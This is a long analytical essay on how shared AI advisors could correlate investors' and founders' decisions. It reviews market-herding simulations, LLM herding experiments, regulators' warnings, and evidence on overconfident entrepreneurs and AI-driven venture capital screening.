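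The feedback loop of 1987, in which selling triggers more selling, plays a small part in these results. Most of the harm came from the first wave of simultaneous selling. Even in a harsher version, where every client had an automatic rule and large orders moved prices more, Kohli's estimate of κ reached only 0.06, which would turn a 4% fall into one of about 4.3%.

Kohli also replayed past crises with the software managing 10% of the market. Each percentage in the table is the largest fall in an average of the 20 companies in the simulation.

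| Crisis | Fall without the software | Effect of the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, failure of the hedge fund LTCM | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper |
| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower |
| 2011 euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper |
| 2020 pandemic | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper |
| 2022 | 17.8% | No clear change |

In the fast crash of 2020, the software sold into a market that was already falling. In the slow decline of 2008, it sold early and bought again before prices reached their lowest point, which made the final fall slightly smaller. The same rules can therefore calm or deepen a crisis, depending on how quickly it develops.

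The exact sizes deserve little weight, because what appears to be the same baseline market has extreme falls of 141 basis points in one set of runs and 195 in another. Kohli's software contains no language models, and the market has no professionals who deliberately buy what the software sells, as some would in reality. Alsahli (2026), in *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, expects private investors who use the same AI tool to make the same mistakes, and sees an opportunity in this for fund managers who judge independently. If enough of these managers act on it, they will limit the fall.

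Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from the number of assets. Ross and colleagues' market has one, so any shared view is a view about the whole market, whereas Kohli's has 20. When Kohli gave clients a falsely pessimistic view of the whole market for five days, the results moved closer to those of Ross and colleagues. When the false view reached every provider's clients, it lowered the index by about 120 to 130 basis points, regardless of the number of providers. When it came from only one provider, the fall depended on that provider's share of clients: 105 basis points with 80%, 67 with 40%, and 19 with 10%. Concentration therefore does matter in Kohli's model when one provider is wrong about the whole market.

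When an AI advisor's clients make their own decisions, the difference between advising them to swap one investment for another and advising them to get out of shares may matter more than the number of providers. Frightened clients mostly ask about getting out. They still have to place the order, which takes time and lets some of them reconsider. But an advisor can also recommend an automatic rule, such as a stop-loss order, which sells a share once its price falls to a set level. If thousands of clients separately accept the same level in a calm month, they will all sell at the same moment when the price falls to it.

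### Less copying, same mistakes

AI could also calm markets, because it seems less likely than people to follow a crowd. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, repeats a herding experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and states what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. A computer then picks one trader to trade, and the price adjusts.

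In the first version, the price fully reflects the information in earlier trades, so traders should always follow their own signal. The professionals did so 46% of the time and the AI models 61%. In the second version, the price adjusts more slowly because the market maker who sets it doesn't know whether there has been any news, so copying the crowd can be profitable. The professionals followed their own signal 51% of the time and the AI models 97%. The models never joined the crowd in either version, and when they ignored their signal and traded, they traded against it.

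Their independence came partly from a mistake. In nearly two thirds of their written explanations, the models valued the asset from their own signal and ignored what the other trades revealed. In one case, the price was 15.52 after four sales and one purchase, and a model considering a bad signal calculated that the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100 and decided to buy. But the price already implied a chance of only about 15.5%, and a bad signal should have reduced that to about 7%.

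A habit of buying after a fall would help stop a baseless panic. But when the bad news is real, it would delay the necessary fall in price and cost the buyers money. Financial firms may therefore train models out of this habit. After Hansen and Lee told the models when copying was the best choice, the models copied the crowd in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units.

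The experiment also can't show whether AI would make investors' decisions less correlated, because a computer drew each trader's signal separately. Outside the laboratory, an investor's private signal is often an advisor's interpretation of public news. Investors who rely on the same model then share its mistakes, even if they don't copy each other.

Hansen and Lee found an example of such a shared error when they changed the colours of the signals. The original experiment used white for good news and blue for bad. The models' average results barely changed when green meant good news and red meant bad. But when those two colours were swapped, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade every time, even though the instructions explained the colours. If everyone in a market had relied on that model, they would all have sold on good news without paying attention to each other.

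The other three models did not make the same mistake, and the newest of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, behaved much as it had before. This suggests that better models will make fewer errors of this kind, and that a market with several advisors has some protection against them. Hansen and Lee average their results over four models, which represents a market where all four are equally popular. They say that model monoculture is not their focus.

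AI traders may not usually buy after a fall. Kohli cites research in which language models' return forecasts followed recent trends about three times as strongly as people's did. A model that predicts a falling share will keep falling would advise clients to sell. The models in Hansen and Lee's experiment had to solve a probability problem, whereas most investors ask about a real company with a price chart and news.

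### The race to sell first

An advisor can start a rush to sell even when its advice is right. *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, a column in World Commerce Review, explains that in a crisis banks stop trying to maximise profits and try to survive. The first bank to act decisively is the most likely to succeed, so each has a reason to sell before the others.

Suppose each investor owns an asset worth 100. An investor who keeps it will have 100 if the others keep theirs, but only 70 if they sell. An investor who sells now will get 95 if the others keep theirs and 80 if they sell. Keeping the asset is the better choice only if the chance that the others will sell is below one third. Investors who estimate that chance separately will disagree, so some will sell while others keep the asset or even buy more. If they all take the estimate from one advisor, they will all keep the asset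 if the estimate is 30% and all sell if it is 35%, and in either case their behaviour will seem to justify the estimate.

A shared advisor could therefore stop a panic as easily as start one. In *AI financial crises*, a VoxEU column, the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann similarly argue that AI may stabilise or destabilise the system, depending on how severe the shock is, the AI's objectives and how its users respond to each other. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), they use game theory to show that AI can make crises faster and more severe by amplifying existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing. They suggest in the column that stress which once took days or weeks to develop could now take minutes or hours.

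Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) add that AI by itself does not seem to be a fundamental threat to financial stability. An investor who has borrowed nothing and doesn't need the money soon can ignore a temporary fall, whatever an advisor predicts about other investors. The danger is greatest for investors who can't wait, such as funds that have to repay loans.

The speed they describe also depends on software that can trade by itself. People who read advice and then place an order are slower, which gives exchanges and central banks more time to respond. Exchanges can suspend trading, as they already do after very large falls. Danielsson (2025) warns in *AI and financial stability* that switching off the AI would be harder, because firms that depend on it may be unable to operate without it and the shutdown could cause more disruption than it prevents.

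### What fund holdings reveal

Most of this evidence comes from simulations and experiments, but Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, looked for signs of convergence in large US investment managers' quarterly holdings reports. They scored the similarity of managers' portfolios from 0 (no holdings in common) to 1 (identical proportions). The average rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 between late 2016 and 2022, peaking at 0.131 in mid-2020. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%.

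The increase may be real, but the case that AI caused it is weak. Meng and Chen start their AI period in late 2016, when machine learning was spreading among asset managers, but index funds were also growing. Alsahli reports that they went from 34% of US fund assets in 2016 to 55% in 2025, and index funds hold nearly the same shares by design. Over the same years, the largest technology companies rose faster than the rest of the market, which increased their weight in existing shareholders' portfolios even without any trading.

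Meng and Chen try to isolate the effect of AI with an instrumental variable. This is something that influences whether managers adopt AI but has no other influence on how similar their portfolios are. Theirs multiplies two numbers:

- the proportion of a manager's 2013–2015 portfolio in the 50 most widely held stocks
- the average portfolio similarity of all other managers in the quarter

Neither number measures AI. A manager who started with popular shares will look more like other managers whenever those shares gain weight in everyone's portfolio, whatever the reason. The instrument is therefore connected to similarity in a way that doesn't involve AI. The published first-stage results also appear to use the instrument to predict similarity, although the method requires it to predict AI use.

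Meng and Chen's second instrument replaces other managers' similarity with Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which is related to AI, but it keeps the proportion in popular shares. They control for index investing and large companies, and they find no comparable effect when they substitute words such as "blockchain" for AI. These checks help, but the main instrument still consists largely of the outcome it is meant to explain. Meng and Chen describe their causal evidence as "suggestive".

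They also report a correlation of 0.55 between yearly mentions of AI in company filings and portfolio similarity, which they call statistically significant at the 1% level. With only 10 to 12 years of data, a correlation of that size would not be significant even at the usual 5% level. Any two series that rise over the same period will also tend to correlate.

The study's estimate that AI makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger comes from its theory. It uses the formula 1/(1 − r), the same form as the feedback loop above, with r between 0.15 and 0.35. The figures for how prices moved from minute to minute in past crashes also come from the model, not from trading records. The main data end in 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the study provides almost no evidence about AI advisors.

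### What supervisors expect

Financial supervisors consider correlated AI decisions a plausible danger that may grow quickly, and most of their recent statements concern software that acts by itself. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* (2024) lists possible benefits of AI, including better risk management and easier trading. It also warns of faster and more volatile markets under stress and of dependence on a few AI suppliers. Market participants surveyed by the IMF named herding and market concentration among the main risks.

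The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, named market correlations as one of four AI-related vulnerabilities in 2024, alongside dependence on outside suppliers, cyberattacks and faulty models. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) describes this list and reports that the three largest suppliers provided 44% of the third-party AI models in British financial firms by 2024, up from 18% in 2022. The board's October 2025 report, summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025), examines how authorities can monitor such dependence. If Kohli is right, authorities can use supplier shares to estimate how far one supplier's error could spread, but not how likely clients are to sell together.

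In June 2026, the FSB (2026) proposed 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI, and it has since finalised them. They cover each institution's governance and how it develops and uses AI. Firms that all follow good practice can still react in the same way, as users of portfolio insurance did in 1987, when each had a sensible reason to limit losses.

The Bank of England has been the most specific about herding. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, expected AI risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*. The committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. In April the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to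 Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is running simulations that focus on herding.

In June the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that AI agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility and might require new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the committee considered in its assessment what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

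Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) led its coverage of that assessment with the money that technology companies are borrowing to build AI, rather than with herding. The Bank of England expects the largest of these companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The two risks could combine in a single market fall if investors ask their AI advisors whether to sell the shares and bonds of the companies that build AI.

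## Why an economy can gain from bets that lose money on average

If an AI advisor tells everyone to sell, the effect soon appears in prices, but if it tells everyone not to start a company, there is nothing to observe. That advice does harm only if some of the companies were worth starting. Most people who take long shots lose money, so discouraging them usually benefits them. Society can still lose, for three separate reasons: other people receive much of what a successful venture produces, founders who trust their own judgement reveal what they know, and the best of a varied set of attempts tends to be better than the best of a set of similar ones.

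### Benefits that go to other people

A spillover is a benefit or harm that a project brings to people other than the one who undertakes it. Suppose a venture costs 1 and has a 1% chance of success. If it succeeds, it yields 150 to society, including 60 to its founder. On average, the founder gets back 0.6 and so loses 0.4, while society gets back 1.5 and so gains 0.5. An honest, calibrated advisor that serves the founder will advise against it.

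If a thousand founders go ahead anyway, about ten succeed. Together the founders spend 1,000 and get back about 600, while everyone else gains about 900.

This argument does not depend on correlation. Founders with separate advisors, each accurate and loyal to its client, would also turn these ventures down. AI matters because it makes accurate advice affordable for people who would otherwise go ahead on a mistaken estimate.

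With these payoffs, a founder profits on average if the chance of success is above 1/60, or 1.67%, and society profits if it is above 1/150, or 0.67%. Honest advice stops some ventures that society wants, but only those with chances between these two figures. If every founder overestimated their chances by a factor of 2.5 (150/60), they would start exactly the ventures from which society gains. If they overestimated by more, they would also start ventures that cost society more than they bring in.

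William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gain from innovation in US business between 1948 and 2001. They kept about 7% at first, and competition reduced that share by about a fifth each year. The 2.2% isn't directly comparable to the 40% in the example, because Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on capital, while the founder's 60 includes the money they put in. A low share also doesn't show that honest advice would stop many ventures, because a founder who keeps a fiftieth of the gain can still earn back their costs several times over.

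Investors have probably paid for some spillovers by mistake. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of Nordhaus's paper, suggests that part of the "New Economy" bubble in technology shares may have come from investors overestimating how much of the gain innovators would keep. Better advice would have saved those investors money, but the public would have had fewer internet companies as a result.

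Spillovers can also be negative. A founder who copies existing booking software and takes half its customers may earn 60 while adding almost nothing for society. An honest advisor would still recommend the venture to the founder, even though society doesn't need it.

### Founders who ignore the crowd

In an information cascade, people stop acting on their own information, so the group stops learning. *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) proposes that overconfident people partly correct this problem. Because they ignore what others do, their actions reveal private information that everyone after them can use.

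*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review that Welch co-wrote, explains the mechanism with an example in which only the second person is overconfident, and only slightly. Instead of tossing a coin when their signal conflicts with the first person's choice, this person follows their own signal, so the first two choices reveal both signals exactly. With signals that are right 70% of the time, the outcomes are:

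- In 49% of cases both signals are right, and a correct cascade begins.
- In 9% both are wrong, and a wrong one begins.
- In 42% they disagree, and the third person starts afresh, with the usual 75.3% chance that the group ends up right.

The group's overall chance of settling on the right choice is 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.753, or 80.6%, compared with 75.3% without the overconfident person. That person is no worse off, because when the evidence is balanced, their own signal is as likely to be right as a coin toss.

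Stronger overconfidence makes people's own decisions less accurate. Someone who ignores an established cascade is right 70% of the time, but would be right about 75% of the time by following it. However, such people contradict a wrong cascade 70% of the time and a correct one only 30% of the time, so frequent contradictions are evidence to everyone else that the crowd is wrong. Bernardo and Welch conclude that the best proportion of overconfident people balances the information they reveal against their higher rate of failure. That proportion depends on the group's size, how overconfident these people are and how accurate private information is.

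Only a few people in a large group need to ignore everyone else and act on their own signal for errors to become rare. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, proved that errors disappear fastest if the t-th person does this with a probability proportional to 1/t. For signals that are right 70% of the time, their formula gives a probability of about 24/t. The first 24 people would all act on their own signals, but the thousandth would have only about a one in 42 chance of doing so. That comes to roughly 110 people in the first thousand and 280 in the first million. The chance that the t-th person is wrong then falls towards about 7/t, whereas in an ordinary cascade it stays at 24.7%.

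Bernardo and Welch's entrepreneurs have to ignore the crowd completely because, as Peres and colleagues explain, a wrong cascade can still last forever if they are only modestly overconfident. When everyone has the bias, a milder form works better. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) examines groups whose members all underrate the quality of each other's information. Slight underrating improves the group's decisions, but too much makes them worse, as does overrating.

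The models assume that people see what others chose but not how it turned out. In practice, people can see how ventures turn out, but only the ones someone tries. Bankruptcies therefore correct the mistake when many people wrongly rush into an industry, but if everyone wrongly stays out, nobody finds out that the idea would have worked. Founders who ignore the consensus are therefore most useful where the consensus is that an idea won't work.

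An AI advisor would remove this benefit only if it won over those few founders. There is little evidence about who they are, but Kharazian's finding that the heaviest buyers of AI are largely venture-backed companies suggests that some of them may be among its first clients. An advisor could also make these founders unnecessary by pooling what each client told it and passing the evidence on, so that the group learned from everyone's signals and not just from their choices.

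### The best of many attempts

A group that searches for one outstanding idea cares about its best attempt, not its average. Let the quality of attempt i be

xᵢ = √r C + √(1 − r) eᵢ

where C is common to all attempts, eᵢ belongs to one attempt alone, and all of them are independent normal draws with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any two attempts then have a correlation of r. (*Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses the same split.) C moves every attempt up or down together and averages zero, so the expected quality of the best of n attempts is

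E[best] = √(1 − r) mₙ

where mₙ is the expected best of n independent draws. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed more generally how to derive such results for correlated draws from those for independent ones. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, m₁₀₀ is 2.51. The table shows how the best of 100 attempts changes with r.

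| Correlation r | Expected best of 100, in standard deviations | Independent attempts with about the same expected best | Effective number for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 2.44 | 84 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 2.10 | 34 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 3 | 1.1 |

Correlation does much less damage to the best attempt than to the average. At r = 0.05, the group has lost more than four fifths of its diversification but very little of its ability to find something good. The effective numbers of two or three from Kohli's formula therefore describe the danger to a bank or a pension fund but exaggerate the danger to discovery.

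Good advice can also compensate for lost variety. At r = 0.5, the best of 100 attempts is 0.73 standard deviations worse than with independent attempts. If the advisor improves every attempt by more than that, the best one is still better than it would have been with independent, unaided attempts. The improvement has to be larger when there are more attempts, about 1.1 standard deviations for 10,000. These figures assume a normal distribution, which probably understates the stakes, because a few ventures produce most of the gains.

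### Learning from a shared source

The formula covers a single round of attempts. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) simulates an organisation that learns over many rounds. Its members hold some right and some wrong beliefs about the world. The organisation updates its official beliefs from members whose beliefs are more accurate, while all members gradually adopt the official ones. If they adopt them quickly, everyone agrees before the organisation has learned much from anyone, and the remaining errors become permanent. Slow learners keep their unusual beliefs long enough for the organisation to pick up the correct ones.

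March argued that organisations refine their existing practices faster than they explore new ones, which helps them at first and harms them later. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* extends March's simulation and finds that free experimentation helps a great deal, though organisations should not overdo it. It also finds that a little staff turnover offsets the harm from adopting official beliefs too fast.

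An AI model that learns from what people write, and then advises the same people, resembles March's organisation. Whether such advice helps at all in the long run depends on a puzzle about human culture raised in *Does biology constrain culture* (Rogers, 1988). Suppose that behaving correctly is worth 1 and working out what is correct yourself reduces that by 0.3, so people who investigate get 0.7. Copying someone from the previous generation avoids this reduction, but in each generation there is a 10% chance that the world changes and the old behaviour stops working.

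When half the population investigates, copiers are right about 82% of the time and do better than investigators, so more people copy. Less new information then comes in, and the copiers' success rate falls. The shift stops when that rate reaches 70%, with about 26% of people still investigating. Everyone then gets 0.7 on average, the same as if nobody could copy.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to this kind of model. At every step, the AI matches the population's average behaviour, and anyone can learn from it without penalty. In the long run, about 58% of people behave correctly, the same share as when people can learn only on their own. This share doesn't change when learning from the AI carries a smaller penalty or is more reliable than learning from other people.

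This conclusion is weaker than critics of AI advice need, because the free source leaves the group neither better nor worse off. *Model 18*, a tutorial on simulating social learning, also shows that a different learning strategy resolves the paradox by raising the average. In the example above, suppose people copy first and investigate only if the copied behaviour fails. They lose the 0.3 only 10% of the time, so they average 0.97. But they have to be able to tell quickly that the advice was wrong. Someone who copies a recipe can tell the same day, while a founder may need years.

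The group can fall behind if AI also narrows the spread of what people produce. In a model by Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, each generation learns a skill from the most skilled person it can find. Most learners fall short of that person and a few surpass them. Let α be the average shortfall and β the spread of outcomes. If all N people in a group learn from its best member, the highest skill grows in each generation by

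β(0.58 + ln N) − α

Zhong and colleagues assume that people who let AI do most of the work have both α and β cut by half. That halves the rate of growth given by the formula. People who take suggestions but do the work themselves have α cut by 20% and β by 5%. In a group of 100, they progress faster than people without AI if α is more than about 1.3 times β.

In the simulation, the group that relies heavily on AI leads at first, but the group that takes suggestions overtakes it after 18 generations. Heavy reliance still becomes more common, because each individual who adopts it does better than their neighbours. These results depend on the assumption that heavy use halves the spread. Studies have found such a reduction, but its size here is a guess. The more useful lesson for AI advisors is that taking advice and handing over the work can have opposite effects on the same group.

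### AI-driven science

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of shared advice about where to search. It simulates 100 research teams, each making 20 yes-or-no decisions about its method, and the value of each decision depends on some of the others. In each round, a team may copy a more successful neighbour, try changing one decision it has the expertise to judge, or ask an AI. The AI covers ten of the decisions and recommends the most successful team's current choices on them to everyone.

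The effect depends on how much the AI's ten decisions and the other ten depend on each other. When the two sets are mostly independent, the teams end up with better methods than they would have without AI if they use it at low to moderate rates, but the advantage shrinks as they use it more. When the two sets are heavily dependent, AI helps little at best and does harm at high rates of use, because a choice that suits the leading team may not suit a team whose other decisions differ.

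Fazelpour and colleagues also found that early gains from AI can be misleading. The gains are substantial in the first tenth of the simulation, but teams that can judge only five decisions by themselves keep just a small part of them. For teams that can judge fifteen, the gains often turn into a loss, because everyone settles on one approach before the teams' own exploration has found a better one. Across all settings, AI reduces the variety of methods during the search by 25% on average. Some of this reduction is harmless, since teams also become more alike when they agree on something good.

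Recommending a randomly chosen method from the top tenth of teams helps only when the decisions are separable. An AI that works out the best single change for each team helps much more widely, and at low rates of use it keeps methods as varied as they were without AI, or slightly more. It does better still when teams spend their own time exploring the decisions that the AI doesn't cover. But this personalised AI always knows which change is best, an ability that no real advisor has. (A version that sometimes made mistakes did slightly worse, with the same general pattern.)

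If ventures work in the same way, uniform advice is safest for businesses made of standard parts. The founder of a dental software company can take pricing advice from an AI without rethinking the product. In a battery company, the chemistry, the factory and the choice of first customer depend on each other, so a rule that worked for the last successful company may be wrong for the next.

### Too many entrants, often in the wrong places

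Overconfidence is common among founders. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Kryptonite of Smart Decisions?* cites a survey in which 81% of 3,000 entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 70% or more, and a third put it at 100%. About half of new US companies fail within five years. The case for tolerating overconfidence assumes that it leads people into ventures with large benefits for others, but much of the evidence suggests that it doesn't.

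In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had people choose whether to enter a market with a limited number of winners. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50 and every other entrant lost $10, so five surplus entrants reduced the group's profit to zero. More people entered when skill decided the ranking than when chance did, especially among volunteers who knew beforehand that skill would count. According to *Overconfidence*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics, Camerer and Lovallo's explanation was that people forgot that the other volunteers had also come because they thought they were good. An advisor could correct this mistake by telling each founder how many equally confident rivals are likely to enter.

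The same chapter describes a later experiment by Don Moore and colleagues, where too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered ones that looked hard. If founders behave like this, misplaced confidence leads more of them to start booking software companies and fewer to start battery companies. Correcting that confidence would make their choices more varied.

*Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* shows mathematically that imperfect judgement can lead too many people to start ventures, even if they are not overconfident on average. Suppose a venture is worth starting only if it has a 12% chance of success, and every available venture has a 10% chance. If half the founders estimate 5% and the other half 13%, their average estimate is 9%, which is too low. Yet the second half still start ventures, and those ventures lose money on average. In the paper's model, founders who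 succeed are also less confident than those who fail. More accurate advice would therefore reduce the number of ventures without making anyone more timid.

Inventors are poorly paid for the risk they take. In *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003), Thomas Åstebro studied 1,091 Canadian inventions, of which only 75 reached the market. Six of those returned more than 1,400%, but 60% of the 75 lost money. A portfolio of all the inventions would have returned 11.4% a year, which is above the risk-free rate but below the long-run return on early-stage venture capital funds. Inventors therefore made money on average, although the typical inventor lost money. Some groups of inventions that an independent agency had picked out in advance had much higher returns, so good advice could have distinguished better prospects from worse ones.

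Two sets of trials tested what happens when founders learn to judge their ideas more rigorously. In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues (2020) gave 116 Italian start-ups the same general course, but taught a randomly chosen group to state predictions about their business and test them as a scientist would. The trained founders earned more and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but no more likely to quit. In a replication with 759 firms (2024), trained founders did abandon more ideas. The trials are encouraging because better judgement should also keep founders from wrongly dropping good ideas. But they measured only the firms' own results, so they can't show whether any of the abandoned ideas would have greatly benefited others.

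### Overconfident chief executives

Studies of large companies are more favourable to overconfidence. *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe, 2011) found that companies with overconfident chief executives had more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The relationship was stronger in more competitive industries. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh, 2012) found that such companies also got more patents and citations from a given research budget, but only in innovative industries. Companies with overconfident chief executives also had more volatile share prices.

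Both studies measure confidence partly by whether chief executives keep stock options they could profitably cash in, since keeping them leaves much of their wealth tied to one company. Someone who likes risk might do the same, so the measure mixes mistaken beliefs with risk appetite. Innovative companies may also prefer to hire bold leaders. The results still suggest that confidence is most useful where there is something new to discover. A company can also afford several failed projects, while a founder can't. For smaller businesses, *Overconfident entrepreneurs* reports preliminary evidence that overconfident founders invest more in innovation and add economic value on balance, but borrow more often from expensive informal lenders.

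### Paying founders instead of misleading them

If misplaced confidence is useful only because it gets certain ventures started, a government could subsidize those ventures and tell founders the true odds. In the spillover example, a subsidy of 0.4 makes a calibrated founder who cares only about expected money willing to go ahead. Other people gain 0.9 on average, so they are still 0.5 better off after paying for the subsidy. A prize of 40 for success has the same expected cost, because the government pays it only 1% of the time.

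For a founder who dislikes risk, a subsidy paid at the start is very different from a prize for success. Suppose the founder has savings of 5 and logarithmic utility. The subsidy has to be about 0.87, slightly less than other people's expected gain. A prize alone would have to be about 20 billion, so no realistic prize makes up for a 99% chance of losing a fifth of the founder's savings. Prizes can work through investors who spread their money over hundreds of ventures, but individual founders need money at the start.

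Some practical evidence also supports grants. Sabrina Howell found in *Financing Innovation* (2017) that early-stage research grants from the US Department of Energy roughly doubled a small firm's chance of later raising venture capital. Larger, later-stage grants had no such effect.

Whoever awards the money has to know which ventures have large spillovers, or copycats will claim it too. Prizes reduce this problem by paying only for results, but somebody has to define the result in advance, which is hardest for the most unusual ideas. Nobody has to select ventures when overconfident founders fund their own, but those founders spend their savings whether or not the spillovers are large.

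Money is also a poor substitute for the information that independent founders reveal. If a subsidy pays everyone to launch, others can no longer infer from a launch that the founder had a good private signal. A prize preserves more of that information, because only people who believe in their idea will compete for it. Neither a subsidy nor a prize adds variety if all the applicants got their idea from the same advisor. A funder who wants variety has to pay for different approaches, even when one looks best.

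## What AI has done so far to the choice of new ventures

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies and earn most of their profit from a few very successful ones, so they have more reason than most investors to pay for different approaches. Dozens of these funds use machine learning to choose companies, and some began doing so years before anyone could consult a chatbot. They offer one of the longest records of how AI affects the choice of new ventures.

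### Fewer failures and fewer breakthroughs

Bonelli (2023), in *Data-driven Investors*, studied how venture capitalists' choices change after they adopt such tools. He compared each startup's business description with those of earlier venture-backed startups in the same industry to tell familiar businesses from new ones, and called this measure "backward-similarity". Booking software for vets would score high after ten years of similar products, and a new battery chemistry would score low. The score can be too low when a founder describes an old business in new words.

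Funds that adopted the tools shifted towards startups that closely resembled earlier ones. Among these, they became better at picking companies that survived and raised more money. But they also became less likely to back companies that later went public or obtained highly cited patents. In the HEC Paris interview *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, Bonelli explains that data on past startups are informative about similar companies, but not about breakthroughs.

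A fund can therefore back fewer failures and still earn less. Suppose it invests 1 in each of 50 startups. Without the tool, 30 return nothing, 18 return 2 each and two return 30 each, for a total of 96. With the tool, only 20 return nothing, 29 return 2 each and one returns 30, for a total of 88. The public may lose more than the fund does, since most of the gain from a breakthrough goes to people outside the fund.

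A fund that has become more cautious might both buy a screening tool and pick safer companies, so Bonelli needed a reason for adopting the tools that was unrelated to caution. He used the launch of Amazon Web Services, which let startups rent computing power instead of buying servers. This made software and web companies cheaper to start, so more of them appeared. Funds that invested in those industries then had more candidates to evaluate, which gave them a reason to automate.

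The method works only if cloud computing did not change investors' choices in some other way, but it probably did. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018), Michael Ewens, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found that lower startup costs led investors to put small amounts into many companies and abandon more of them. A smaller share of the innovation that followed was in complex technologies, which are expensive to test. Even without AI, this could explain some of the shift away from breakthroughs. It wouldn't explain why the funds also became better at avoiding failures, which fits Bonelli's account better.

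Each of these funds built its own platform to track and score startups, so they did not share an advisor. Bonelli did not measure whether the funds' portfolios became more alike, but he compared startups with the past record of a whole industry, not of a single fund. Funds that move towards that record are moving towards the same group of businesses, even if they use different software.

### Familiar businesses in unfamiliar places

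In *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists*, Crumling (2024) found that similar tools widen investors' search. She followed 927 US funds from 2010 to 2022 and counted a fund as data-driven from the date it hired its first data scientist or similar employee. After that hire, funds made 15% more investments a year outside California, Massachusetts and New York, which together receive 73% of the venture capital invested in US startups.

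That increase is only about half an investment a year, which implies the funds previously made about three such investments a year. In areas with fewer than 25 venture investments over the previous five years, the increase was 60%, but this was only one extra investment every six or seven years. Funds that specialised in one industry also became about 40% more likely to invest in another.

Growing funds might hire data scientists and look for investments farther away at the same time. To check this, Crumling looked at funds that hired a venture partner. These funds also made more investments afterwards, but only in the three main states.

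Crumling's findings are compatible with most of Bonelli's, because she measured where a startup is and he measured what it does. A tool that searches Ohio for the kind of software company that succeeded in California would produce both results. Their findings on rare successes are harder to reconcile. Crumling found that data-driven funds' investments outside the three states failed more often than those inside them, but also led more often to a stock market listing or a valuation above $1 billion. Since these investments are a small part of most portfolios, they could produce big successes at a higher rate while the funds as a whole backed fewer breakthroughs.

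In a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Crumling describes a newer version of the research, which finds an increase of about 20% a year in investments outside a fund's usual places and industries. These distant investments are more likely than ordinary ones to become major successes if they survive the early funding rounds, but that doesn't mean they are more likely to succeed overall. Suppose 60 of 100 ordinary investments survive and six of them succeed, while 40 of 100 distant ones survive and five succeed. The distant survivors have the higher success rate, 12.5% against 10%, but the distant investments produce fewer successes in total.

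The first investment by a data-driven fund also seems to attract others. In regions with little venture capital, later activity rose by roughly 10% to 30%, and more startups received their first funding. Some of this growth might have happened anyway, because the tools tend to find areas where people are already starting more companies.

The shift was strongest for first-time founders and those who had not attended elite universities, two groups that investors' own networks tend to miss. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, found a similar problem in French data on companies with and without venture capital. Investors favoured men, graduates of elite schools and founders based in Paris. These founders did succeed more often, but investors exaggerated how much the characteristics mattered. Investors' choices were therefore correlated before they used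 AI. A tool that corrects this shared bias could make the founders they back more varied, even if every fund used it.

### What the partners get to see

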